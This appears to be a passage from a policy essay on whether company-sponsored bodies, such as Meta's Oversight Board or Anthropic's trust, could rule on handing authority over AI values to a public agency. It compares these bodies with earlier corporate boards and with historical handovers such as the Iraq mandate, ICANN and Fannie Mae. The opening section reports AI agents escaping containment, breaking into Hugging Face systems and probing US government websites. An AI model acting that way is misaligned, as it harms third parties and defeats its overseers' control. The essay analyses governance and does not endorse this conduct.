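OpenAI stopped some of its own work several times in 2026. In July, models it was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain. Afterwards OpenAI suspended some research, including two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models. It announced this in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes the slowdown throughout as the company's own choice and does not mention the committee.

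A second pause followed in September. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The company promised to resume only once it was confident it had further safeguards. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) linked the pause to a separate incident on September 20, in which a research model got out of a restricted training environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1.

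While training was paused, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The committee has the power to delay a release, but the public explanation came from an employee and did not suggest that the committee had intervened.

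No public evidence shows that the committee ordered either training pause or the delay. It may have pressed for them in private, as it presumably did with the two delays Kolter described. OpenAI also had plenty of its own reasons to stop, since lawmakers were angry and its agents were in the news. The committee's only publicly known role is overseeing the investigation into the Hugging Face incident, a task OpenAI gave it.

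What the committee knew beforehand matters more. On June 27 OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by agents to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed the tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these events or about earlier escapes. Kolter has a right to any safety information that goes to the company's board. But if staff didn't realise how serious the problem was, they may not have told the board, in which case that right would not have kept him informed.

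An overseer with its own staff might have investigated. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company. The company must supply the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for oversight, and the Foundation's view prevails if they disagree about what is reasonable, so it could apparently have had such staff by asking. Not For Private Gain's members campaigned against the reorganisation and tend to interpret silence negatively. But Taylor, who chairs both boards, himself called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" at the trial and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

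### Google's external council

Google gave outsiders much less power and changed its mind much sooner. On March 26, 2019, it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, who would meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google did not have to follow the council's advice.

The conflict was about who was on the council. Google had chosen all eight members, including Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition for her removal because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Others objected to the membership of the head of a drone company. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. On April 4 Google dissolved the council, saying it could not work as the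 company had wanted in the current environment.

The council had existed for nine days and had not met. Google presumably wanted some members whom conservatives would trust, which is a sensible aim for a body that advises on technology for everyone. But Google had chosen the members alone, so critics treated each name as a statement of the company's own views, and Google could not point to a neutral selection procedure in reply. An arbiter of AI values would attract at least as much argument over its members. If its sponsor can abolish it with a blog post, the sponsor may respond to that argument by doing so before the arbiter has decided anything.

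### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, tried for years to get an overseer that its owner could not control. When Google bought it in 2014, DeepMind's founders got Google to promise an ethics board that would oversee the use of their technology. Neither the names of the board's members nor its decisions ever became public.

The founders then sought more independence. According to a May 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report, they thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build, and one of their ideas was to use the kind of legal structure nonprofits use. They wanted something close to a handover, in which Google would keep paying for the research but give up some authority over it.

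Google ended the talks in 2021. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that spring that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

DeepMind had no legal power to insist, so nobody broke a rule. DeepMind had lost more than £450 million in 2018 and again in 2019, and Google had covered the losses. An owner who has paid that much is understandably reluctant to give up control of the result. DeepMind's founders were in the strongest position to bargain before the sale, when they could still refuse to sign. By 2021 their only real threat was to resign, and Google could wait to see whether they meant it. A promise to settle the terms of a handover later has the same problem, because the party that must give up control usually becomes richer and harder to persuade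 in the meantime.

### The resignations at Axon

Axon formed an AI ethics board in 2018, with members from universities, civil liberties work and policing. The board advised Axon on new products before the company sold them, and Axon could reject the advice.

The board spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser. In May 2022 it voted eight to four against even a small trial with police departments. Later that month, a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and on June 2 Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop such attacks. The plan went much further than the trial the board had rejected, because it would have placed drones inside schools and linked them to live surveillance cameras.

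The board published its objections the same day. Its members disagreed about whether police should ever have such drones, but all objected to how Axon had gone about it. Within days Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company was pausing the project. Nine members resigned anyway because they had lost confidence that Axon would listen to them.

So the board got the result it wanted, though perhaps not because of its advice, which Axon had already rejected once. Smith reversed his decision after several days of bad press, and the board's statement had contributed to that press. Its members could speak with authority because they had studied the drone for a year, and they were free to speak because Axon had not required them to stay silent. But most of them had left the board, so the company had fewer informed critics, and it later replaced the board with a different advisory group.

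### Formal power and what came of it

| Body | Strongest formal power | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | Could dismiss the chief executive | He returned in four days, and three of the four directors who had opposed him lost their seats |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release | Two formal requests for delay, with no reported resistance |
| Google's council, 2019 | Could give advice | Google dissolved it before it met |
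| DeepMind's proposed structure | None unless Google agreed | Google refused |
| Axon's ethics board, 2022 | Could give advice | Axon paused the drone, and nine members resigned |

Formal power was a poor predictor of the result in these cases. The body with the most power lost most completely, and the company backed down in the case of one of the weakest. Legal powers still have some value. DeepMind had none and got nothing, and OpenAI's committee may get its delays without a fight because everyone knows it could order them. But a legal power settled the outcome only to the extent that the people affected by the decision would accept it.

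Employees mattered most in two of the conflicts. At OpenAI they defended the chief executive against his overseers, and at Google they turned against an overseer their employer had picked. Employees don't automatically support management, and an arbiter could try to earn their support. OpenAI's directors gave staff one sentence of explanation, while Axon's board had a year of work and a recorded vote to support its position. If an arbiter published its conditions for a handover well in advance, along with regular assessments of whether the company met them, it would at least not have to explain itself for the first time during a crisis.

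Like the newspaper disputes, these cases are a biased sample. In 2019 Axon's ethics board advised against putting facial recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed. Few people outside the field remember that decision, although it was a clearer success than the drone case. The delays at OpenAI are an even better example of this bias. The committee formally asked for them, but the public knows this only because Musk sued and a lawyer questioned Kolter under oath.

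The distortion could be large. Suppose overseers at various companies object to 100 decisions. In 90 cases, the company changes its plans after a private conversation. The other ten become public, and the company wins eight of them. A reader of the news would conclude that overseers lose 80% of the time, when they lost only 8%. But if the overseers had quietly given way in those 90 cases, the news would look the same even though they would have lost 98% of the time.

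## Who has judged the end of interim authority in other settings?

The overseers at OpenAI, Google and Axon argued with the companies about people and products, but none had to decide whether a company's authority should end. Governments have faced this decision about their own temporary authority. Britain governed Iraq on the understanding that it would leave once Iraq could govern itself. The United States supervised the internet's address system until a private body was ready to take over. In 2008 a US agency took control of two failing mortgage companies for what the Treasury secretary called a "time out". Britain and the United States eventually gave up their authority over Iraq and the address system, but the agency still controls the mortgage companies 18 years later.

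### Iraq and the Permanent Mandates Commission

After the First World War, the victors governed former Ottoman and German territories as mandates of the League of Nations. Each ruling state had to report every year to the Permanent Mandates Commission, a panel of about ten experts, most of them from countries without mandates. The Commission could ask questions and advise the League's Council, but it couldn't order the ruling states to do anything.

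The League's founding treaty didn't explain how a mandate would end. In 1929 Britain announced that it would support Iraq's admission to the League in 1932, which would end the mandate there. Only afterwards, in January 1930, did the Council ask the Commission to suggest general conditions. According to the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twentieth Session* (1931), the Commission answered that a territory needed:

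- a settled government that could keep essential services running
- the ability to maintain its borders and its independence
- the ability to keep the peace everywhere in the territory
- enough money for the ordinary needs of government
- laws and courts that gave equal justice to all

The new state also had to guarantee such things as protection for minorities and freedom of worship. No AI company has published equally clear conditions for a handover. But Britain had already chosen the handover date when the Commission wrote its conditions.

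The Commission called a people's readiness "a question of fact and not of principle", which required careful observation over a long enough period. It couldn't make those observations itself, because it didn't visit the territories or hear petitioners in person. Its main evidence on Iraq was a British report on the country's progress from 1920 to 1931. Britain's High Commissioner in Baghdad, Sir Francis Humphrys, came to Geneva to answer questions about it.

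Petitions were the main alternative source of information, but they also went to the mandatory power for comment. In 1930 Captain Hormuzd Rassam petitioned on behalf of Iraq's Assyrians and other non-Muslim minorities, who feared what would happen to them once Britain left. He asked the League to send a commission of enquiry. Britain replied that he had collected his supporting letters as part of a campaign. It disputed some of his allegations and admitted others that it considered minor. Pierre Orts, the Belgian member who reviewed the exchange, found Britain's explanations broadly satisfactory, but he also thought the minorities' fear was so widespread that there must be good reasons for it. He recommended that Iraq give guarantees before the mandate ended, but did not recommend the enquiry Rassam had requested.

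The Commission's chairman could also reject a petition without discussion. In 1931 he rejected a protest against France's mandate in Syria and Lebanon because the protest's aim was incompatible with the mandate. He also rejected a request to improve Western Samoa's status because it didn't concern how the territory was run. Petitioners could complain about how a mandatory power used its authority but could not ask whether that authority should end.

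One case showed the Commission that Iraq might not meet its conditions. Iraqi courts had awarded property belonging to the Bahá'ís, a religious minority, to other people, and in March 1929 the League's Council asked Britain to put this right. By the autumn of 1931 nothing had changed, according to the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twenty-First Session* (1931). Humphrys agreed that the courts had been unjust and estimated there had been more than a hundred consultations about a remedy, but said Iraq's parliament would not vote for restitution. Orts concluded that Iraq's government was too weak to protect a minority's rights against the majority. Humphrys answered that in eleven years Britain had not questioned the justice of any other Iraqi court decision, but that record depended on what Britain had chosen to question.

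The Commission accepted Britain's proposal anyway, partly because Humphrys assured it that Britain would bear the moral responsibility if Iraq proved unworthy of confidence. Iraq promised to protect its minorities and joined the League in October 1932. In August 1933 Iraqi troops killed hundreds of Assyrians, many of them in the village of Simele. By then the mandate had ended, and Britain faced no penalty under the moral responsibility it had accepted. The League Assembly's *Resolution on Mandates* (1946) recalled the League's part in helping Iraq towards independence and praised the Commission's work.

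Britain had reasons to end its rule in Iraq early. Governing the country was expensive, and a 1930 treaty let Britain keep air bases there after independence. An AI company could have similar reasons. It might gladly hand over the part of its authority over AI values that attracts complaints, such as the rules on political topics, while keeping control of the private guidance and the training. An arbiter would therefore need the power to refuse a premature or partial handover as well as to order an overdue one.

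### Visits and deadlines under the United Nations

The United Nations replaced mandates with trusteeship after the Second World War. The members of its Trusteeship Council were split evenly between states that ran trust territories and states that did not. The ruling state still wrote an annual report, but the Council could also hear petitioners in person and send missions to the territory. These missions usually came about every three years, on dates agreed with the ruling state, so that state's own reports remained the main regular evidence.

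The visits did produce independent opinions. In 1954 a mission to Tanganyika, now part of Tanzania, suggested that the territory could govern itself within 20 to 25 years. Britain objected to any timetable. Tanganyika became independent seven years later, in 1961, so even the mission had greatly overestimated how long the handover would take.

The United Nations avoided most of the problem in Italian Somaliland by setting a date. When Italy became the territory's trustee in 1950, it accepted a ten-year term. Somalia became independent in July 1960, a few months early, and nobody had to rule that it was ready. But a deadline doesn't make the successor any stronger, and Somalia's army overthrew its elected government in 1969.

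### South Africa's refusal to leave

South Africa held a League of Nations mandate over South West Africa, now Namibia, and wanted to annex the territory. After the League dissolved, South Africa refused to put the territory under UN trusteeship. The International Court of Justice advised in 1950 that South Africa still had its duties under the mandate but did not have to accept trusteeship.

Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, then sued South Africa over its treatment of the inhabitants. In 1966 the judges split seven to seven, and the court's president used a casting vote to dismiss the case on the ground that the two countries had no legal interest of their own in it. The inhabitants did have an interest, but only states could bring cases to the court. Similarly, the 2023 rules of Anthropic's trust gave Claude's users no right to sue.

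The UN General Assembly declared in October 1966 that South Africa's mandate over South West Africa (now Namibia) had ended, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice advised that South Africa had to leave. But the UN could not make it go. South Africa stayed until 1990, more than 23 years after the declaration, and left after a long war and years of international pressure.

### How the United States gave up its role in internet addresses

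Computers find websites with the help of a master list of top-level domains, such as .com and .uk. A California nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), manages changes to that list and coordinates the numbers that identify devices. It used to do so under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, and the NTIA approved each change to the list.

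The United States had always described this role as temporary. In 1998 the Commerce Department planned to finish the transfer by September 30, 2000, but the government kept extending the arrangement past that date. In March 2014 NTIA (2014) announced that it would transfer its role to what it called the global multistakeholder community, meaning the companies, engineers, governments and public-interest groups that help run the internet.

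NTIA published its conditions at the start. A proposal had to have broad support and had to:

- support and strengthen decision-making by this community
- keep the address system secure and stable
- meet the needs of the people and organisations that depended on it
- keep the internet open

NTIA also refused to accept "a government-led or an inter-governmental organization solution" (quoted in NNSquad's *NTIA Announces Intent to Transition Key Internet Domain Name Functions*), which ruled out the United Nations. The process had a working deadline because the contract was due to expire on September 30, 2015, according to Webnames.ca's *U.S. Government To Transition Key Internet Domain Name Functions*.

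NTIA asked ICANN to organise the discussions, although ICANN stood to gain from the result. Milton Mueller, a professor at Syracuse University, warned that ICANN wanted autonomy "like all organizations" and would need other forces to keep it in check (CircleID, 2014). If the US government simply left, nobody could use a contract to pressure ICANN.

The community responded with two connected plans. Groups representing domain names, internet numbers and technical standards each wrote a proposal for their own area, and a committee combined them. A separate group wrote new rules to make ICANN more accountable. It first wanted a form of membership with strong rights under California law. After ICANN's board objected in 2015, the group settled for a weaker version in which a new body, the Empowered Community, could appoint and remove ICANN's directors. The Empowered Community can also reject budgets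 and bylaw changes, so its powers over ICANN are in some ways broader than the Long-Term Benefit Trust's powers over Anthropic.

The timing of these changes mattered because ICANN wanted the contract to lapse, and NTIA would not allow that until ICANN adopted the new bylaws. After the transfer, ICANN would have had much less reason to accept new limits. Like NTIA, DeepMind's founders had leverage before they sold their company to Google, because they could still refuse to sell.

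NTIA extended the contract by a year to allow time to finish the work. It received both plans in March 2016 and found in June that they met its conditions. Congress had insisted on watching closely. ICANN (2014) collected reactions, including one that it was "vital that Congress maintain close oversight", and legislators used spending bills to delay the transfer. Four states sued at the last minute to stop the transfer, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract expired on October 1, 2016.

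NTIA set the conditions for ending its own role and judged whether the proposal met them. This probably worked because the government wanted to leave, especially after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance made its role harder to defend abroad. It also had little to lose, because its part in changing the master list was mostly procedural. If NTIA had decided to stay, ICANN and the community would have had no legal way to force it out, though the published conditions would have made an insincere refusal more embarrassing.

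### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac after 18 years

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them for investors. In September 2008, when both were close to collapse, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) put them into conservatorship, taking over the powers of their managers, directors and shareholders. The agency said its director would end the conservatorship when the companies were safe and solvent again, but it gave no date.

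FHFA already regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so the same agency ran the companies, supervised them and decided whether they could leave conservatorship. In 2025 its director, Bill Pulte, also became chair of both companies' boards.

The US Treasury had a financial reason for the conservatorship to continue. It had put about $190 billion into the companies, and in 2012 it and FHFA changed the terms so that nearly all the companies' profits went to the Treasury. For several years this kept them from building up the capital they would need to leave. Shareholders sued, but in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) the Supreme Court held that FHFA had acted within its powers as conservator. The 2008 law largely bars courts from interfering with those powers. The same ruling allowed presidents to dismiss FHFA's director at will, which made the agency that decides when the conservatorship ends even less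 independent of the administration.

The companies have been keeping their profits again since 2019, but they still have far less capital than they need. Kaufman (2026), in *Fannie and Freddie Are Staying Put*, puts the gap at about $328 billion, partly because the Treasury's $192 billion stake doesn't count as capital. Together the companies earned about $29 billion in 2024. At that rate they would need more than eleven years to fill the gap from profits. The Treasury could close much of it sooner by converting its stake into ordinary shares, so the government partly controls whether the condition for its own departure is met.

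The Trump administration planned to sell shares in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026) reported in November that the effort had dissipated. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he imagined dealing with the companies' ownership "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). An analyst cited in *GSEs' futures to remain uncertain, possibly for years* (Finkelstein, 2026) thought the time available in 2027 was also shrinking as attention moved to the 2028 election. The investor Bill Ackman, whose fund owns shares in both companies, wants the conservatorship to end by the close of 2027 (McAlinden, 2026, *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman*).

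A badly handled release of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from conservatorship could raise mortgage rates for millions of people, and Congress has never agreed on what the companies should become. These are respectable reasons to wait, but they also applied in 2010 and will probably apply in 2035. Because there is no end date or agreed successor, each administration can reasonably leave the decision to the next.

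### What separated the handovers from the delays

| Case | Conditions | Successor | Outside evidence | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Written after Britain chose a date | Iraqi government | Petitions, with Britain's replies | 1932 | Ended on time |
| Somaliland | A fixed term | Somali government | UN visits and a UN council in the territory | 1960 | Ended slightly early |
| South West Africa | None that South Africa accepted | The territory's people | Petitions and court cases | None | Ended in 1990 |
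| Internet addresses | Published in 2014 | ICANN, under new rules | Public comments and hearings in Congress | 2015, then 2016 | Ended in 2016 |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Solvency, later detailed capital rules | None agreed | Published accounts | None | Continues after 18 years |

The cases with a deadline ended close to it, and the cases without one lasted for decades. But most of the holders that accepted deadlines wanted to leave. Britain and the United States did, whereas among the holders without deadlines, South Africa wanted the land and the Treasury was collecting the profits. Italy is a partial exception because it had wanted its former colony back but accepted the ten-year limit as a condition of getting any authority at all. Five cases are too few to show how much of the difference came from the deadlines and how much from the holders' wishes.

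The internet case suggests that intending to leave is not enough. The US government said in 1998 that it intended to give up its role, but it kept it for another 18 years. It left only after it had published conditions and the people affected had designed a replacement.

Evidence seems to matter more for getting the decision right than for whether anyone makes one. Fannie Mae's accounts are public, but that has not led to a decision. The Mandates Commission approved Iraq's release despite poor evidence, and the Assyrians' experience shows how much evidence matters for getting such a decision right.

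### AI values have no agreed successor

In each successful handover, it was clear who would take over. The League could assess whether Iraq's government was able to run essential services because Iraq already had a government. Interim stewardship assumes that a more legitimate holder of authority over AI values will appear, but there is no agreement on who that is for a model used all over the world, so an arbiter has no institution whose readiness it can assess. In this respect, the AI companies' situation is most like the conservatorship, where disagreement about what should come next has helped to keep a temporary arrangement in place.

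The authority also comes from a different source. Britain and Italy held territories under international agreements, and FHFA acts under a law that Congress could change. AI companies got their authority over AI values by building the models. Nobody granted it to them on terms, so no outside body can withdraw it because the companies broke them. A legislature could take it away, but it would first have to create rules like those the League and the UN already had.

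Mandates are also an uncomfortable comparison because they were a form of colonial rule. Foreign governments decided when other people were fit to govern themselves, and the League did not ask Britain or France to pass the same tests. A developer judging whether a public agency was ready to take over could apply a similar double standard. It might require the agency to make almost no mistakes in shaping a model's behaviour, even though developers' own models do not always follow the rules written for them.

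## Could the Board or the trust rule on a handover today?

There is no agreed successor to AI companies' authority over AI values, but governments could create a candidate within a few years. If they did, Meta's Oversight Board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would be the closest thing each company has to an arbiter, but neither could give a binding ruling on a handover. The Board could publish a reasoned opinion, which Meta could ignore. The trust could try to change who runs Anthropic, and could do so without publishing an opinion.

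### An agency asks for the final say

Suppose twenty democracies sign a treaty that creates an agency for AI values. The agency may take over writing the rules that a model's users cannot override, but only if the developer agrees. If it could compel developers, courts would enforce its orders and nobody would need a separate arbiter. The agency hires 200 people, holds public hearings and drafts rules on how models should handle political questions. Then it asks Meta and Anthropic for the final say over their models' values.

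Both companies say it is too early. They point out that the agency has never trained a model, that one of its member governments has already pressed it to change a draft, and that most of the world's people live outside the twenty countries. The agency replies that it can hire engineers, that it refused to make the change, and that nobody voted for the companies' rules either.

### Before Meta's Oversight Board

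The agency could not bring this complaint to the Board, which takes appeals from users about posts and questions referred by Meta. The agency could post something on Facebook and appeal if Meta took it down, but the Board would rule only on the post. The Board's bylaws define its purpose as deciding on "important pieces of content" and advising on Meta's content policies, and a chatbot's values do not clearly fall under either.

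The Board might comment on a handover when deciding a case about a chatbot's answer that someone had posted. More realistically, Meta would ask for a policy advisory opinion. That would let Meta, the party that wanted to delay the handover, decide whether the Board considered the matter and write the question. Meta could put the burden of proof on the agency rather than itself by asking "Is this agency ready?" instead of "What still justifies Meta's control?"

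The Board could request Meta's private rules and test results as evidence, and Meta could refuse on the same grounds as in cases about posts. The Board would have no rights against the agency. An agency that wanted to win would presumably volunteer a lot of evidence, though perhaps not its correspondence with the government that had pressed it.

If the Board decided that the agency was ready, it could recommend a handover, and Meta would have to reply publicly within 60 days. Meta could refuse. The recommendation would have no legal effect, so the agency could not enforce it in court. The Board could criticise Meta again, but it depends on Meta for funding after 2028.

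An opinion in Meta's favour might influence later panels for longer. According to Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), panels generally defer to past decisions. Facebook wrote that rule for cases about posts, and it may not cover advisory opinions. Still, a later panel would probably feel some pressure to explain what had changed since the Board last said "too early".

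### Before Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's trustees could take up the agency's request without waiting for a case. When Cuéllar joined them, Anthropic described their work as choosing directors and advising the board and leadership on AI's benefits and risks. Advising on a handover fits that description. But the agency would have no right to an answer, so the trustees could ignore the request.

The trustees have a stronger right to information than the Board does, and they might also get help from the board of directors' committee on safety and risk. KSL reports that the committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, whom the trust elected, and Chris Liddell, whom it probably elected. The trustees could not instruct either director, but both directors could question staff.

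In his new job, Cuéllar would probably write Anthropic's reply to the agency, so the trustees would be assessing a former colleague's argument.

Suppose the trustees decide that the agency is right and management will not listen. They cannot order a handover, so they need four of the seven directors to vote for an agreement with the agency. The founders choose three directors, who would presumably vote against. KSL quotes Anthropic's filing as calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and founders who believe that could sincerely think any successor premature. The trustees would therefore need all four of their own directors:

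- They could replace three of them with people who seemed to favour a handover, though a new director might change sides.
- If the designated director opposed the handover, the nominating committee and the employees could block a replacement, and the proposal would fail.
- If one of the trust's seats were empty, its side would have only three votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized members", a phrase that counts empty seats.

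The directors would also have to weigh the financial interests of stockholders. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that its listing had closed with the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. A director who thought a handover would badly reduce the value of stockholders' shares would have a lawful reason to hesitate.

Even after a successful vote, a later board could decline to renew the handover agreement or look for a way out of it. The company could make the handover more durable by writing it into its charter, but that generally takes a stockholder vote, which the founders control. So without the founders' consent, the trustees could probably achieve only a handover that a later board might reverse.

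If management refused to carry out the board's decision, the directors could dismiss the chief executive and hope that enough staff stayed. But if the trustees did nothing, the agency could not sue them under the 2023 terms, and it might never learn their reasons.

### What makes a successor legitimate?

Even with extra powers, an arbiter would still have to judge whether the agency had a better claim to authority than the company. Philosophers have worked out some of what that judgment involves.

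Seth Lazar, who writes about AI and political power, separates three questions about power in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022): what someone uses it for, how they use it, and who has the right to use it. The last two can be easy to answer. For example, nobody asks for a fair procedure when one person has power over another only because the other is in love with them. They become harder when the stakes are high and someone is using power to govern. Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) describes governing as setting and enforcing rules, and in particular shaping power relations among the people governed. Rules on how a widely used model answers political questions fit that description fairly well.

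In the invented dispute, the companies mainly object that the agency would write worse rules or apply them clumsily, while the agency mainly argues about who has the right to set the rules. Both could be right, since a company may write excellent rules that it has no right to impose. An arbiter therefore could not settle the dispute by comparing the quality of the two sets of rules.

Lazar sides with the agency on who should hold authority. He argues that the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more important it is that its authority comes from those people. In *Lecture I* (2024), he asks on what basis AI labs could consider themselves democratically authorised to pursue such disruptive technology. But he also thinks the most powerful AI systems are too inscrutable to meet even basic standards of legitimacy, such as publicity. That problem would remain if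 the agency took over the model.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers should look for fair principles that people could endorse despite their deep disagreements about morality, without trying to establish which moral theory is true. On this view, an arbiter should pay more attention to how the agency arrived at its draft rules than to whether the arbiter likes them.

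The most usable standard was designed for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define legitimacy as the right to rule. People have moral reasons to comply with a legitimate institution's rules, or at least not to interfere, even when they would have preferred different rules. Buchanan and Keohane warn against granting this status only to fully just institutions, because people disagree about justice and because progress towards it needs institutions that work. They propose three criteria, which an arbiter could apply to the agency:

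| Criterion | What it asks | The invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | Does the institution avoid persistent serious injustice, above all violations of basic human rights? | Probably passes |
| Comparative benefit | Does it do more good than the available alternatives? | Uncertain, and the main alternative is the company |
| Institutional integrity | Does it keep to its own procedures and goals? | Too new to have much of a record |

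They also hold that legitimacy normally requires the continuing consent of democratic, rights-respecting states, but that this consent isn't enough, partly because democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners. The agency has the consent of twenty such states. People in other countries could fairly object that it doesn't answer to them, but they could make the same objection to Meta and Anthropic.

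By this standard, expecting the agency to make mistakes is a weak reason to refuse a handover, because the company makes mistakes too. It would be a much stronger reason if the agency gave in to governments. An arbiter would therefore need evidence of how the agency behaved when a member government pressed it, and neither the Board nor the trust could demand that evidence.

### Could these people apply the standard?

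The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes the Board's job as checking whether Meta acted in line with its own policies, values and human rights commitments. Experience with human rights would help its members apply the first criterion. But checking a company against its own promises does little to prepare them to decide whether a treaty protects an agency's staff from ministers, or whether a given budget is enough to test a model.

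Anthropic's trustees are probably better qualified than the Board's members to judge a public agency. Bernanke led a central bank, an unelected institution that governments often try to influence. According to 凤凰网, Shah was a managing director of GiveWell, a nonprofit that assesses charities. He therefore has experience judging whether organisations achieve what they claim. Cuéllar, the trustee who knew the most about law, has left. The Board's members, however, have much more practice at explaining a judgment in public.

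Neither group represents the people a handover would affect. The Board's panels at least include someone from the region a post mainly concerns, whereas the trustees Bernanke, Fontaine and Stubbs built their careers mostly in American institutions. Users have no part in choosing either body's members and cannot remove them. Buchanan and Keohane worry that in modern states, so many officials stand between voters and decisions that the public's influence becomes "merely nominal". The Board and the trust lack even that indirect link to the public.

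A defender could reply that users authorise a company, and indirectly its overseers, by choosing its product, but this consent means less when users have few alternatives. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a weak country that would suffer badly outside the WTO hardly joins voluntarily, so its consent does little to make the rules legitimate. Someone who dislikes Claude's defaults can switch to another chatbot, so their consent means more than the weak country's. But an employee's consent means less if their company has adopted Claude, and every large competitor also writes its own rules.

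Representation may not be essential if the communities affected accept the arbiter anyway. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that what counts as legitimate depends partly on which communities must accept an institution's authority, and that starting from democratic standards prejudges the question. For a handover, those communities would include the company's staff, the agency's twenty member governments and the public. Anthropic's staff might trust a ruling from Shah and Bernanke, but the governments would probably ask why people selected through Anthropic's structure should rule on a treaty that governments had signed.

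### Would the arbiters lose anything?

A handover at Meta would leave the Board's main work intact, because users would still appeal decisions about posts. But some members want the Board to oversee AI companies, and the agency would compete with it for that role. Those members might therefore judge the agency unready, or think the Board would be a better successor.

Anthropic's trustees own no shares, and they would still elect four directors after a handover. But those directors would control less, because the agency would have the final say over Claude's values. The trustees would lose influence and perhaps some prestige, which might bias them against a handover. A trustee might also be biased in favor of one, since presiding over the first handover of its kind would be a memorable achievement.

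These conflicts are milder than the company's own. In Vermeule's ranking, they resemble the conflict facing judges whose institution might lose a little power. They would matter less than the Board's need for Meta's money or the possibility that a trustee hopes for a job at Anthropic.

### The case for using them anyway

The Board and the trust already have some access to the companies. The trustees can ask Anthropic for confidential material, and the Board has spent years learning which of Meta's answers need follow-up questions. A new tribunal would need time to learn how a constitution, private guidance and training fit together, and the companies might share less with it.

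They could also be quick. The Board has procedures for deciding urgent cases within 30 days, whereas the United States took more than two and a half years after publishing its conditions to give up its role in internet addresses. A delay that long could matter a great deal for AI models, because developers release new ones several times a year. But nobody needs to decide within a month who should hold authority for decades, so speed would be most useful for narrower questions, such as whether a company is withholding records from the agency.

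Both bodies are somewhat independent of management and more independent of governments. The Board's members stood up to a government over Hun Sen's video. If the member government that pressed the agency also wanted to use the handover to influence a model's political answers, people with that record might be more inclined to object than an arbiter appointed by governments.

Supporters can also point out that nobody else is ready to rule on a handover. Buchanan and Keohane's warning about making "the best the enemy of the good" applies to arbiters as well as to their successors. It is better for the company to decide after its overseers have looked at the evidence than to decide alone, provided that outsiders know how far they can rely on the overseers' approval.

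### The case against

Neither the companies nor the public have asked the Board or the trust to rule on a handover. Buchanan and Keohane use the term "duty dumping" for assuming that an institution has a duty simply because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. Arguing that the Board or the trust should rule because nobody else is ready comes close to this. If nobody else is ready, either body could be useful, but that doesn't give it the right to decide.

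The trust's ruling would also depend on a handful of individuals. Frazier, speaking to Stokel-Walker, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". That gamble may be reasonable when the trustees are choosing directors, since Anthropic and its investors accepted it and would bear much of the loss if it failed. It is harder to justify for a decision about authority over the public, who had no chance to refuse it.

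The most serious danger is that approval from such a body would make delay seem legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish between having the right to rule and being believed to have it. A ruling that the agency was not ready could lead more people to believe in the company's right to its authority without strengthening that right.

To estimate how much such a ruling should change an observer's mind, suppose the observer initially thinks the agency is as likely to be ready as not. Suppose also that a neutral arbiter is right 90% of the time, while a sponsored arbiter rarely declares an unready agency ready but often says "too early" about a ready one. These error rates are invented.

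| | Neutral arbiter | Sponsored arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| Says "too early" when the agency is not ready | 90% | 95% |
| Says "too early" when the agency is ready | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that a "too early" ruling is correct | 90% | 61% |
| Chance that a "ready" ruling is correct | 90% | 89% |

An observer can trust a sponsored arbiter's ruling against its sponsor almost as much as a neutral arbiter's ruling, but a ruling for the sponsor should raise the observer's confidence in that ruling only from 50% to 61%. The public would probably not discount a ruling for the sponsor this way, particularly if it came with famous names and a long explanation. A press release saying "independent body finds handover premature" would look the same whether the body was neutral or sponsored.

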